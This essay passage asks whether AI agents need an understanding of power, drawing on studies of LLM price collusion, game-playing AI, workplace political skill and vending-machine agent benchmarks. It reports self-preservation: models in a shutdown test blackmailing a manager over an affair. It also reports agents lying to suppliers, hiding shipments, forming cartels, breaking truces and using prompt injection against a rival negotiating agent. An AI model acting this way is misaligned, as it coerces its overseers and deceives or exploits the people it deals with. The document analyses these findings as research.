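Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the other firm. The agents could communicate only through prices. Within 300 rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price. One version of the instructions brought profits close to a monopoly's. Another, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

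The agents' notes contain some reasoning about leverage over the rival. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mention a price war, and nearly all of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues tested whether such thoughts affected prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a warning that cutting prices might start a price war, and let it set its price again. The price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may account for part of the change.

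This is better evidence than the Q-learning results that an agent is using a model of its rival, because changing the agent's stated expectation of the rival changed the agent's behaviour. Nobody trained GPT-4 to set prices in this market. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that such agents learn some of this behaviour from public writing on antitrust cases, perhaps including their own paper. If so, the agents had already learned about retaliation from text, as the byproduct claim predicts. Agents that can write to one another need not signal through their prices, as Andon Labs found with its vending agents.

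*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents do not always apply this understanding. Its experiments mostly used a harsher market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In tests that varied what the agents could see, they reasoned about the rival in 96–99% of their written notes when they saw the full record of both firms' prices, and in 3–6% when they saw only summaries and the rival's prices were hidden.

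The agents that worked from summaries of their own results still did well against ordinary learning algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, one such agent took 71–72% of the total profit against each of four algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple search rule that keeps to recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones, without estimating what the rival will do. The rule matched the agent's final prices more closely than any other they tried. So an agent built on a general model can beat a rival while behaving as if it does not predict the rival's actions.

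Two agents that saw everything also did better when they competed with each other, keeping prices high, whereas two agents working from summaries drove prices down towards cost. An agent that saw everything adapted quickly to a simple rival that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. From the third round, the agent matched the rival's price exactly, and because a tie counted as a sale for both, both prices rose to the highest allowed by round 21. But reasoning about a rival did not guarantee success. One algorithm used the agent's prices to work out what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit.

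Hiding the rival's prices worked as a task-scoped model in this market because the agent could learn from its own profits most of what it needed to set the next price. A manager dealing with a landlord or a key employee gets far less feedback of that kind, since there may be only one chance to ask for lower rent.

### Leverage in an office inbox

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which the other actor was an overseer. According to The Decoder, the models worked as autonomous email agents with access to sensitive company data. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had prompted it to act maliciously.

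According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time in a text-only version of the test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so nearly as often. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so 80% of the time. The headline of Nolan's Fortune report, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), presents the behaviour as a response to threats to the models' goals or existence.

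In Dahl's terms, the secret is the base of the model's power, the threat is the means, and cancelling the shutdown is the response. A model that drafts the email has connected two separate facts and chosen a message that makes sense only if reading it makes the manager more likely to back down. This comes close to answering Carlsmith's question about being turned off.

The obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived. *Teaching Claude Why*, a later Anthropic report (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes the study's cases as "(fictional) ethical dilemmas". The set-up supplied a damaging secret about the person who controlled the shutdown, so the rates are very weak evidence of how often an agent in a real office would come across such leverage or use it. The contrivance matters less when testing whether a model can recognise leverage, since exam questions are contrived too.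 But blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot, and a model could continue the story without working out why the threat would succeed.

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test and none resorts to blackmail. Anthropic credits training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories that show AIs behaving admirably and give their reasons. These results are evidence of what the models do with leverage, but very weak evidence of whether they notice it. A model that writes the threat has probably noticed its leverage, but one that doesn't may have noticed it and chosen not to use it. Training a model on reasons not to blackmail people is also unlikely to remove its knowledge of how blackmail works.

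*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four other failures in models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling. Coaching whistleblowers is the most relevant to leverage, because good advice depends on who would act on a disclosure and how the employer might respond.

Small changes to the blackmail scenario could show whether a model recognises leverage or is only repeating a familiar plot. In one version, everyone in the office would already know about the affair. In another, someone other than the person having the affair would decide on the shutdown. A model that understands leverage should make fewer threats in both versions, while one repeating a plot might keep making them. Researchers could ask models that no longer make threats who in the office could influence the decision and how, then check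 whether the answers change with the facts.

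## Competitive and cooperative tasks

In the simplest games, cooperation if anything requires a model of other people more than competition does. Developers therefore may not be able to keep strategic awareness out of an AI by giving it only cooperative work, as they could if only contests such as price wars and blackmail required such a model.

### Matching pennies and the stag hunt

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. Anna wins a dollar from Ben if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they differ. If Anna shows heads with probability h and Ben with probability q, her average winnings per round are

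(2h − 1)(2q − 1).

At h = ½ this is zero whatever Ben does, so Anna can break even on average without knowing anything about him. If she shows heads 60% of the time and Ben notices, he can always show tails and win an average of 20 cents a round. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy of this kind, which guarantees an average result against any opponent. Anna could still make money by modeling Ben. If she learns that he shows heads 70% of the time, she can always show heads and win an average of 40 cents a round.

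In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. If a hunter's partner chooses stag with probability p, choosing stag gets her 4p on average, which is more than 3 only when p is above 3/4. She can get 3 without thinking about her partner, but she has to estimate p to know whether to try for 4.

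It is hard to estimate p because it depends partly on what her partner expects of her. Suppose a promise from her would raise p from 0.5 to 0.9. Stag would then be worth 3.6 instead of 2, which is 0.6 more than hare, so she can gain by making the promise if she knows its effect. She therefore benefits from knowing how she can influence a partner who wants the same thing she does.

Some cooperation is less demanding. If hare were worth only 1, stag would be the better choice whenever p was above 1/4, so hunting stag would make sense with almost any partner. Hunters in a village where everyone has always hunted stag can keep doing so out of habit. A model of the partner matters most when failed cooperation leads to a large loss and no custom settles what to do.

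### Diplomacy without talking

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, tried one method on both kinds of game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone moves at once, and an attack often needs the support of an ally's unit. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which players can't send messages. Its program, DORA, learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. On each turn it computed an approximate equilibrium among a short list of candidate moves. It searched for better candidates by altering part of a good move, and trained two neural networks on the results, one to judge positions and one to propose moves.

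In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged a score of 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. It had only approximated the equilibrium, so it did not have the equilibrium's full guarantee. An opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

In the full game, the researchers tested one program against six copies of another. A program as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or about 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier program built from human games.

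| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Similar program that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA had some success against human-like players, scoring 22.8% against six copies of a weaker program that imitated people. But two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting point each did badly in games against copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a supporting order must exactly match the order it supports. Two allies who would both gain from attacking a third player must still agree on who attacks and who supports. Either choice can be a stable custom in one population and useless in another, but DORA played as if everyone shared its customs.

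The last row of the table shows how much knowing human conventions can help. That program could not judge a particular ally's intentions from conversation, but its training started from the way people play, and its score against SearchBot was more than three times DORA's.

### Cicero

Meta's next program, Cicero, had to talk with the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combined a language model with a planner. The language model was trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games. The planner predicted what the other players would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose the best response for Cicero.

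To make a prediction, the planner started from what people tend to do in such a position after such a conversation, then shifted it towards whatever would benefit the player in question. The chance it gave to a move a was roughly proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the chance of the move according to human games, Q(a) is how well it serves that player, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose that people in Austria's place keep an agreement 80% of the time, and that breaking it would add 0.1 to Austria's expected score. With λ = 0.1, the odds of betrayal are about 2.7 times what human habit alone suggests, and the chance rises from 20% to about 40%. With λ = 1 it rises only to about 22%. Cicero had no separate test for lies and relied on this calculation to allow for them.

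Cicero also predicted how each candidate message would change the other players' moves, and dropped messages that would lower the value of its own plan. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

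Cicero therefore used estimates of its leverage, but only for the current turn. It had no model of how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so human-level play did not require such a model, at least with five-minute turns. As with AlphaStar, the power it planned for existed only inside the game.

### Language models that bargain and threaten

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, all on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The best all-round agent prepared before speaking, following instructions to set its walk-away price and work out what the other side probably wanted and knew. It reached a deal 81% of the time, and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value its deals created and the 93rd for the share it kept.

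The agent that claimed the most value got its information more directly, by inserting commands into the conversation that made the opposing agent reveal its position. This worked very well for a single sale, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, which would matter to a shop that buys from the same people every month. Nobody tested the effect of the agent's assessment of its opponents separately from the rest of its preparation, so its success only suggests that modelling opponents helps.

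More capable models also seem to bargain better. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents trade goods for 69 employees with $100 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models got better prices and the people with weaker agents didn't notice. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that more capable models realise more of the possible gains and are better at avoiding contracts that leave them worse off. This is some support for the efficiency claim, but arithmetic or patience may explain the better prices as much as any insight into the buyer does.

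*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) measures how well models predict a rival's moves in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model had to assess its rival, forecast the rival's next move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only descriptions, not the scores. Claude's forecasts in the open-ended games were off by 85 points on average.

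In games against other models with no deadline, Claude won all six and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Rivals had learned that GPT-5.2 tended to hold back, and some kept predicting restraint even when the deadline meant that GPT-5.2 would certainly lose if it held back. Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

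These models plainly represented their rivals in some way, but they were bad at judging how a changed situation would affect a rival's incentives. A manager faces the same problem when a patient supplier runs short of cash. The study can't show whether the models would have made forecasts without being told to. The sample is also small, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the reversal. Although a nuclear crisis is a contest, von Neumann's guarantee does not apply because both sides can lose everything.

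### Language models that work together

AI coding agents have trouble cooperating even when they share a goal. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add its own feature to its own copy of the same software, and the two could send messages while they worked. Their changes were then merged and both features tested. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

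The researchers read 50 failures. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it hadn't been. Another 32% involved broken commitments, and 26% poor communication. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not make them succeed more often. This counts against dividing open-ended work among equals. The agents in Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle avoided the problem because each needed only the current position and the previous move. When the pieces of a job overlap, an agent has to make up for what it doesn't know about the whole job with knowledge of its partners.

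Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* to find out where such failures come from. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also quit for a small reward. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice meant it with probability p, using the light is worth 20p − 10 points on average. That beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only when p is above 3/4, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Since the players have never agreed on what the light means, p is about a half, and Alice should remove the wall.

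In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice decided that a lit bulb would usually mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 as Bob assumed it naturally meant "dog". Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. Greater capability therefore does not reliably bring better judgement about a partner, which counts against the byproduct claim for this skill. The small models' success does not clearly show such judgement either, because a merely cautious player would also pay to remove the wall.

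Some remedies work without helping an agent understand its partner better. When Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short text on general principles of coordination, pairs consistently chose the safe 5 points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family coordinate better, perhaps because similar training gives them similar customs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes training an agent with a population of partners at different stages of learning, so that it picks up habits that suit most of them.

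Other results favour modelling the partner explicitly. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that keeps and updates an explicit belief about its partner in a cooperative cooking game. It did better than every other agent tested that was built on a language model. An agent also needs to model what is at stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which a group risks losing its savings if its members contribute too little. For four of the language models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what they gave, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%.

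### What cooperation takes besides prediction

The few successful pairs in CooperBench divided up the roles and files and settled disagreements before either agent started work. To do this, an agent needs some idea of who controls what and whose agreement counts, not just a prediction of what its partner will type next.

Suppose an AI manages a microscopy lab's part in a kidney study. A hospital supplies tissue samples and a third group does the statistics. The study is worth $300,000 to each partner, and each could earn $200,000 on other projects instead. If the statisticians left, the others could replace them for $40,000, or $20,000 each. If the microscopy lab left, nobody could replace its instrument, so the study would end and the hospital and the statisticians would each lose $100,000.

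The hospital's ethics committee must approve any new use of the samples, so the AI might predict perfectly that the surgeon who collects them will say yes and still not get permission. When the lab's work slips by a month, the AI also needs to know that its partners have no substitute, so that it warns them early. A considerate partner needs to know that its withdrawal would cost the others $100,000 each, and a partner who wants a larger share of the money would use the same figure as a threat.

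Contracts and job descriptions can supply much of this knowledge, just as the shared text did for Hayler and colleagues' agents. But whoever runs the study still has to negotiate the contract and decide what to do when the microscope breaks and the contract doesn't mention it.

A political campaign looks most like matching pennies, because with two candidates, any vote share one gains, the other loses. In a simplified model, there is an equilibrium way to divide advertising money among districts that protects a candidate whatever the rival does. Computing that division requires a model of the voters, though, and the campaign also has to raise the money. Many donors give only if they think others will, which makes fundraising a stag hunt with hundreds of players. Endorsements require cooperation too, and they are valuable because the endorser could have refused. An AI that ran the whole campaign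 would need to understand both the competition with the rival and the cooperation among supporters.

Running a business is partly competitive and partly cooperative. A business and its rivals can gain or lose together, as the two firms that set prices could. It also shares an interest with its suppliers, staff and landlord, but has to divide the proceeds with them. Andon Labs' simulated arena, in which AI agents run competing vending machines and can write to one another, mixes competition and cooperation in the same way.

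A research programme is usually the most cooperative of the three, and some of the work, such as a long calculation, involves nobody else. Researchers compete for grants and credit, but they spend more effort dealing with people who want the programme to succeed and who control an instrument, a budget or a permission. An AI running a research programme might rarely have to outwit anyone, but it would still need to know fairly well who could stop the work.

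The AI's overseers belong on that map in all three cases, as partners whose consent it needs. If they plan to take it offline for a week, a competent AI manager has to work out what would stop without it and who could take over. This covers much of Carlsmith's question about being turned off, but here the AI considers it out of ordinary consideration for colleagues. It doesn't cover what would happen if the AI tried to prevent the shutdown, which a cooperative manager has no reason to ask.

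## What human occupations show

Founders know what happens when the money runs out, laboratory heads know which committee can take away their microscope, and campaign managers know whose donation will bring in others. The argument is that an AI doing these jobs would have to know such things too. This is probably the most common reason for believing that competence brings strategic awareness, and it doesn't depend on a theorem's assumptions or a game's rules.

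The weakness of the argument from human occupations is that nearly every adult has strategic awareness, whatever their job. People who stack shelves know that the manager can dismiss them, and small children know which parent is more likely to say yes. If almost everyone has a trait, finding it in founders is not evidence that founding a company requires it. Nearly all founders can also hum a tune, which founding a company does not require. This is one reason Carlsmith warns against inferring what an AI needs from how humans work.

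Differences between people are more informative. If a job depends on understanding power, people who understand it more accurately should do the job better, and their advantage should be larger in work that depends more on other people. Psychologists and management researchers have made both comparisons, though they have rarely measured exactly what Carlsmith defines as strategic awareness.

### Political skill

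Most of this research concerns *political skill*, the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to influence them. The standard questionnaire has 18 items and four parts: social astuteness (reading people and situations), interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity.

In a meta-analysis, *Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, Munyon, Summers and colleagues (2015) found that political skill predicted how well people did their core tasks, even after accounting for personality and general mental ability. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018), in a handbook chapter, *Political Skill*, give the correlations from that analysis as 0.26 for core tasks and 0.38 for contextual performance, which covers things like helping colleagues. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of people with above-average political skill are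 also above average at their core tasks, compared with 42% of everyone else.

Political skill gives a real but modest advantage, which varies a lot between settings. In the analysis, the likely range of true correlations between political skill and performance on core tasks is −0.07 to 0.52, so in some workplaces political skill makes no difference.

Social astuteness is the part of political skill closest to strategic awareness, and Munyon and colleagues found that it was the only one of the four parts that did not predict task performance. Taken at face value, this counts against the argument from occupations, because it suggests that charm and contacts help people at work while insight does not. But astuteness may improve performance through the other parts. Someone who reads an office well will know whom to befriend, and the benefit will show up in her networking score. People may also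 be poor judges of their own astuteness, which would weaken any correlation based on a questionnaire. The comparison was also secondary to the main analysis, so it is only a modest reason for doubt.

Another difficulty is that performance scores often come from supervisors, who are among the people a politically skilled employee influences. Moser, Ebner and colleagues, in *Self‐monitoring and job performance*, examined this problem for a related trait, self-monitoring, which is the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the people around one. Across 35 samples, its correlation with performance was 0.12, and it appeared only when supervisors did the rating, not when researchers measured results. Political skill may have a similar problem. Blickle and colleagues describe a study in which supervisors were less likely to notice flattery from politically skilled subordinates, and rated people as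 more helpful the less flattery they noticed.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a boss's opinion. Blickle and colleagues also report that car salespeople who were both outgoing and politically skilled sold more cars than those with any other combination of the two traits. Making a good impression is also sometimes part of the job. Founders can raise money by seeming competent to investors, although a surgeon who only seems competent is dangerous.

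None of this research suggests that being manipulative helps people at work. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people and found that employees high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain, tended to do their jobs worse. Carlsmith's distinction between understanding power and seeking it seems to apply to employees too.

### Accurate maps of an organisation

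Questionnaires about political skill measure understanding and charm together. A smaller line of research measures understanding alone by asking employees who goes to whom for advice, or who is friends with whom, and comparing each person's answers with the actual ties. Answering accurately is hard because even a group of 25 people has 600 possible ties, as Labianca (2013), a management professor at the University of Kentucky, points out in a lecture.

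The best-known result is from David Krackhardt's 1990 study of a company with 36 employees. Employees who had a more accurate picture of who went to whom for advice had more power in the eyes of their colleagues. This is close to what the argument from occupations needs, although having power is not the same as being good at one's job. Kilduff, in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, cites the same study for the point that how others perceive the relations around a person also affects that person's power to act. For example, an employee might get her way because her colleagues believe she is close to the boss, even if she doesn't know they believe it.

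Krackhardt's result also leaves open whether power or knowledge came first. Powerful people may know more because others tell them things, but they may also have less reason to pay attention. Marineau reports in *Individuals' Formal Power and Their Social Network Accuracy* (2012) that the few earlier field studies and experiments generally supported the view that powerful people are lazy observers of the relationships around them. In his own study of a call centre, however, people with more formal power perceived some relationships more accurately, particularly negative ones.

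To separate cause from effect, researchers need to measure people's knowledge before they gain influence. Aslarus, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Early insight into social network structure predicts climbing the social ladder*, did this with 187 first-year university students who arrived without existing friendships. The students reported their friendships six times during the year. In October and February, some of them also guessed which pairs of other students were friends. The researchers measured a student's influence by how well connected her friends were. By this measure, two students with six friends each scored 0.05 and 0.39.

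By spring, new students held 90% of the 20 most influential positions. Those who knew by October which groups their fellow students belonged to tended to gain influence. The estimated effect was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13), and it remained when the researchers controlled for how outgoing the students were and how many friends they already had. For knowledge of particular friendships, the estimate with the same controls was 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12). The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the study is evidence that knowing the groups helps, but weaker evidence that it helps more than knowing the friendships.

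Gaining influence among students is very different from running a laboratory, and a third trait, such as curiosity about people, could explain both students' knowledge of the network and their rise in influence. Still, the order of events fits the idea that understanding who is connected to whom helps people gain influence. It also suggests that a rough picture is enough at first, because the most influential students had the most accurate knowledge of individual friendships only after the network had settled, when their position may have given them better information.

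The human evidence is mixed on whether understanding other people leads to understanding one's own position. In *Perception of own centrality in social networks* (2025), few participants accurately estimated how popular they were, and even fewer knew roughly how central they were. Those who judged their own position well were no better than others at identifying the network's key members. This is some evidence that people can have one kind of knowledge without the other, which is encouraging for a developer who wants an AI that understands suppliers but not its own situation. But the study measured accuracy, and a person who misjudges her popularity still knows that her employer can dismiss her.

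### Managers' models of a business

In *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity*, Gary and Wood (2011) had people manage a simulated business and compared their understanding of it with their decisions and results. More accurate mental models led to better decision rules, which led to higher performance. Understanding the key principles was enough, even without an accurate picture of the whole environment.

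An earlier paper, Gary and Wood's *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, describes a simulation in which participants manage a product over its life, at one of two levels of complexity. To do well at a task like this, a participant might need to understand that early buyers attract later ones, so a high opening price can lose more sales than it seems to. She would not need to know every customer's reasons for buying.

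This is evidence that success requires a model of how one's actions change things, but hardly any evidence that such a model is a model of power. The key principles concern a market, and no one in the simulation can fire the participant or refuse her a loan out of spite. The finding about key principles also gives some support to people who favour task-scoped models, because it shows that a partial model can lead to good decisions. However, it doesn't show which principles are key when the business has an owner.

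### What differences between people cannot show

These studies compare people who already understand power fairly well. Employers rarely hire people who have no idea how others will react to them, and hardly any such people exist. Comparisons among licensed drivers have the same limitation. Slightly sharper eyesight may make little difference to how safely they drive, even though driving requires sight.

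Selection can also make a strong relationship look weak. Suppose the correlation between political skill and performance would be 0.5 if everyone in the population tried a job, but employers hire only people in the top half for political skill. With bell-shaped scores, the spread of skill among those hired is about 0.6 of what it was, and the correlation falls to

0.5 × 0.6 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.6²) ≈ 0.33.

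Modest correlations are compatible with the necessity claim, since the job might require a minimum level of the skill that every candidate already has, but they do not support it. They weakly support the efficiency claim, because people with more of the skill do somewhat better on average.

### From the physicist to the founder

Occupations differ in how much the work depends on other people's consent. The four below run from least to most.

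| Occupation | Whose consent the work needs | Who else can deal with those people |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physicist | Hardly anyone's for a calculation; a department's for the salary | Head of department, collaborators, grant office |
| Surgeon | The patient, the operating team, the managers who allot operating time | Hospital managers, with the help of rotas and consent forms |
| Sales manager | Customers, who can buy elsewhere; sales staff, who can leave | Head office, for prices and targets |
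| Founder | Investors, early employees, customers, suppliers, landlord | A co-founder or an experienced board member |

If understanding power matters because work depends on consent, it should matter more further down the table. Research on political skill is broadly consistent with this. Blickle and colleagues cite several studies in which political skill predicted performance better the more a job involved dealing with people. *Job demands as a moderator of the political skill‐job performance relationship* reports the same pattern for jobs with "enterprising" demands, which include persuading and leading others and so fit the sales manager and the founder. Employees in that study rated both their own skill and their own performance, so a confident person could have scored high on each.

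At the other extreme, staff at one workplace followed highly formalised procedures under centralised management, so that every customer got the same product. In *The Moderating Effect of Employee Political Skill on the Link between Perceptions*, neither political skill nor any of its four parts correlated with how well these employees did their tasks. The researchers suggest that formal procedures leave less room for office politics. The company had already decided who could ask whom for what, so employees did not have to work it out.

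A hospital contains both kinds of work. When a surgeon operates, the patient has already signed a consent form and an anaesthetist has been assigned. If the surgeon wants to introduce a new procedure, she needs beds, money and the agreement of departments that may lose beds and money as a result. *The contribution of political skill to the implementation of health services change* reviews research on this second kind of work. The studies it covers describe hospital managers who need to know what they can do within the existing power structure, and laboratory managers who develop routines for handling other people's political behaviour. The studies mostly describe how managers cope, so they do not measure how much worse a manager without such awareness would do.

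### When other people supply the political sense

Some people do outstanding work while others look after the politics. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, spent much of his life without a permanent job or home, and his friend Ronald Graham, also a mathematician, handled his money. Erdős knew what money was for, so he did not lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. But his theorems did not depend on that awareness, and Graham could handle the practical matters that did.

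Founders can share the work too. Steve Wozniak designed Apple's first computers while Steve Jobs dealt with buyers and investors. Wozniak could design the computers without judging what an investor would accept, but someone at the company had to. As with the modular chief executive, dividing the job moved the understanding of power to another part of the organisation.

Such an arrangement works only if the specialist knows when to call the partner. Suppose an engineer starts a company with a more worldly friend and agrees to pass every call from a customer or journalist to that friend. At a conference, a stranger asks her when the next version will be ready, and she tells him that it is six months late. He works for her largest customer, which is deciding whether to renew its contract. To keep quiet, she would have needed some idea of who might be asking and what they could do with the answer.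 That takes much less strategic awareness than her friend has, and she would need even less if she never left the workshop.

An AI could take the engineer's place, with a person in the friend's role. The better someone could list in advance when the AI should stop and ask, the less it would need to understand. The formalised workplace managed with a written procedure because its cases repeat. A theoretical physicist's list is short, and much of it is the same every year. A founder's list is the hardest to write, because new people with a say in the company's future keep turning up, and recognising them is part of the founder's job.

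## What AI agents running businesses show

Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop, has let AI agents run both simulated and real businesses and has published parts of their notes and emails. Studies of human managers can't show how someone with no sense of power would do the job, but these records can at least show whether an AI reasons about power when it runs a business with little guidance.

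### One simulated year with a vending machine

Most of the evidence comes from a simulation described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the day of the week and the weather. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap what they promised for something worse. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, and any supplier may deliver late or go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

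Dealing with the suppliers is a reasonable example of open-ended work, since the agent can't know beforehand whom it will find or what they will accept. The owner is much less realistic. The agent's instructions name a company that employs it, but say the company will offer no help and will evaluate the business after a year. To score well, the agent therefore has to deal with suppliers and customers but hardly ever has to predict what an overseer will do.

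In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can write to one another, trade goods and make agreements, but each has its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest results. Each balance below is an average over several runs in which the model worked alone. The last column covers both versions of the test.

| Model | Average final balance, working alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
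|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected collusion |

The order of the lower three is uncertain, because Andon Labs reports a margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's average. All five are also well below what Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach in a year, which is about $63,000, or roughly four times Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That figure is not the score of a person who took the test.

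Andon Labs says the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by switching to better suppliers. Steady tool use has little to do with power, but getting low prices has more to do with it, since a supplier gives way more readily to a buyer who can go elsewhere.

### Floors, truces and wholesale offers

In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 and soon sold at $2.14.

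A one-cent difference matters because Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Suppose two machines evenly split sales of 40 cans a day at $2.15, and each can costs $1.35. Each machine makes $16 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all the sales, it makes $31.60 a day until the other responds. A program that always charged a cent less than its cheapest rival would also have charged $2.14, so the undercutting alone is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had a model of its rivals. Proposing the price floor is better evidence, because its only use is to change what other sellers charge.

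TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting it. Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being told to, offering its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

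Claude Fable 5 had planned something similar in an earlier test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model considered turning a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. The model called this "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

Opus 5's offer and Fable 5's plan come closer to Carlsmith's definition than the price floor does. In its plan, Fable 5 notes that a rival with no other source of stock will have to accept its terms, which Dahl would call the base of its power. It also predicts what this new kind of power would bring about and treats that as a reason to acquire it. The power is small, extending only to one competitor's shelf prices.

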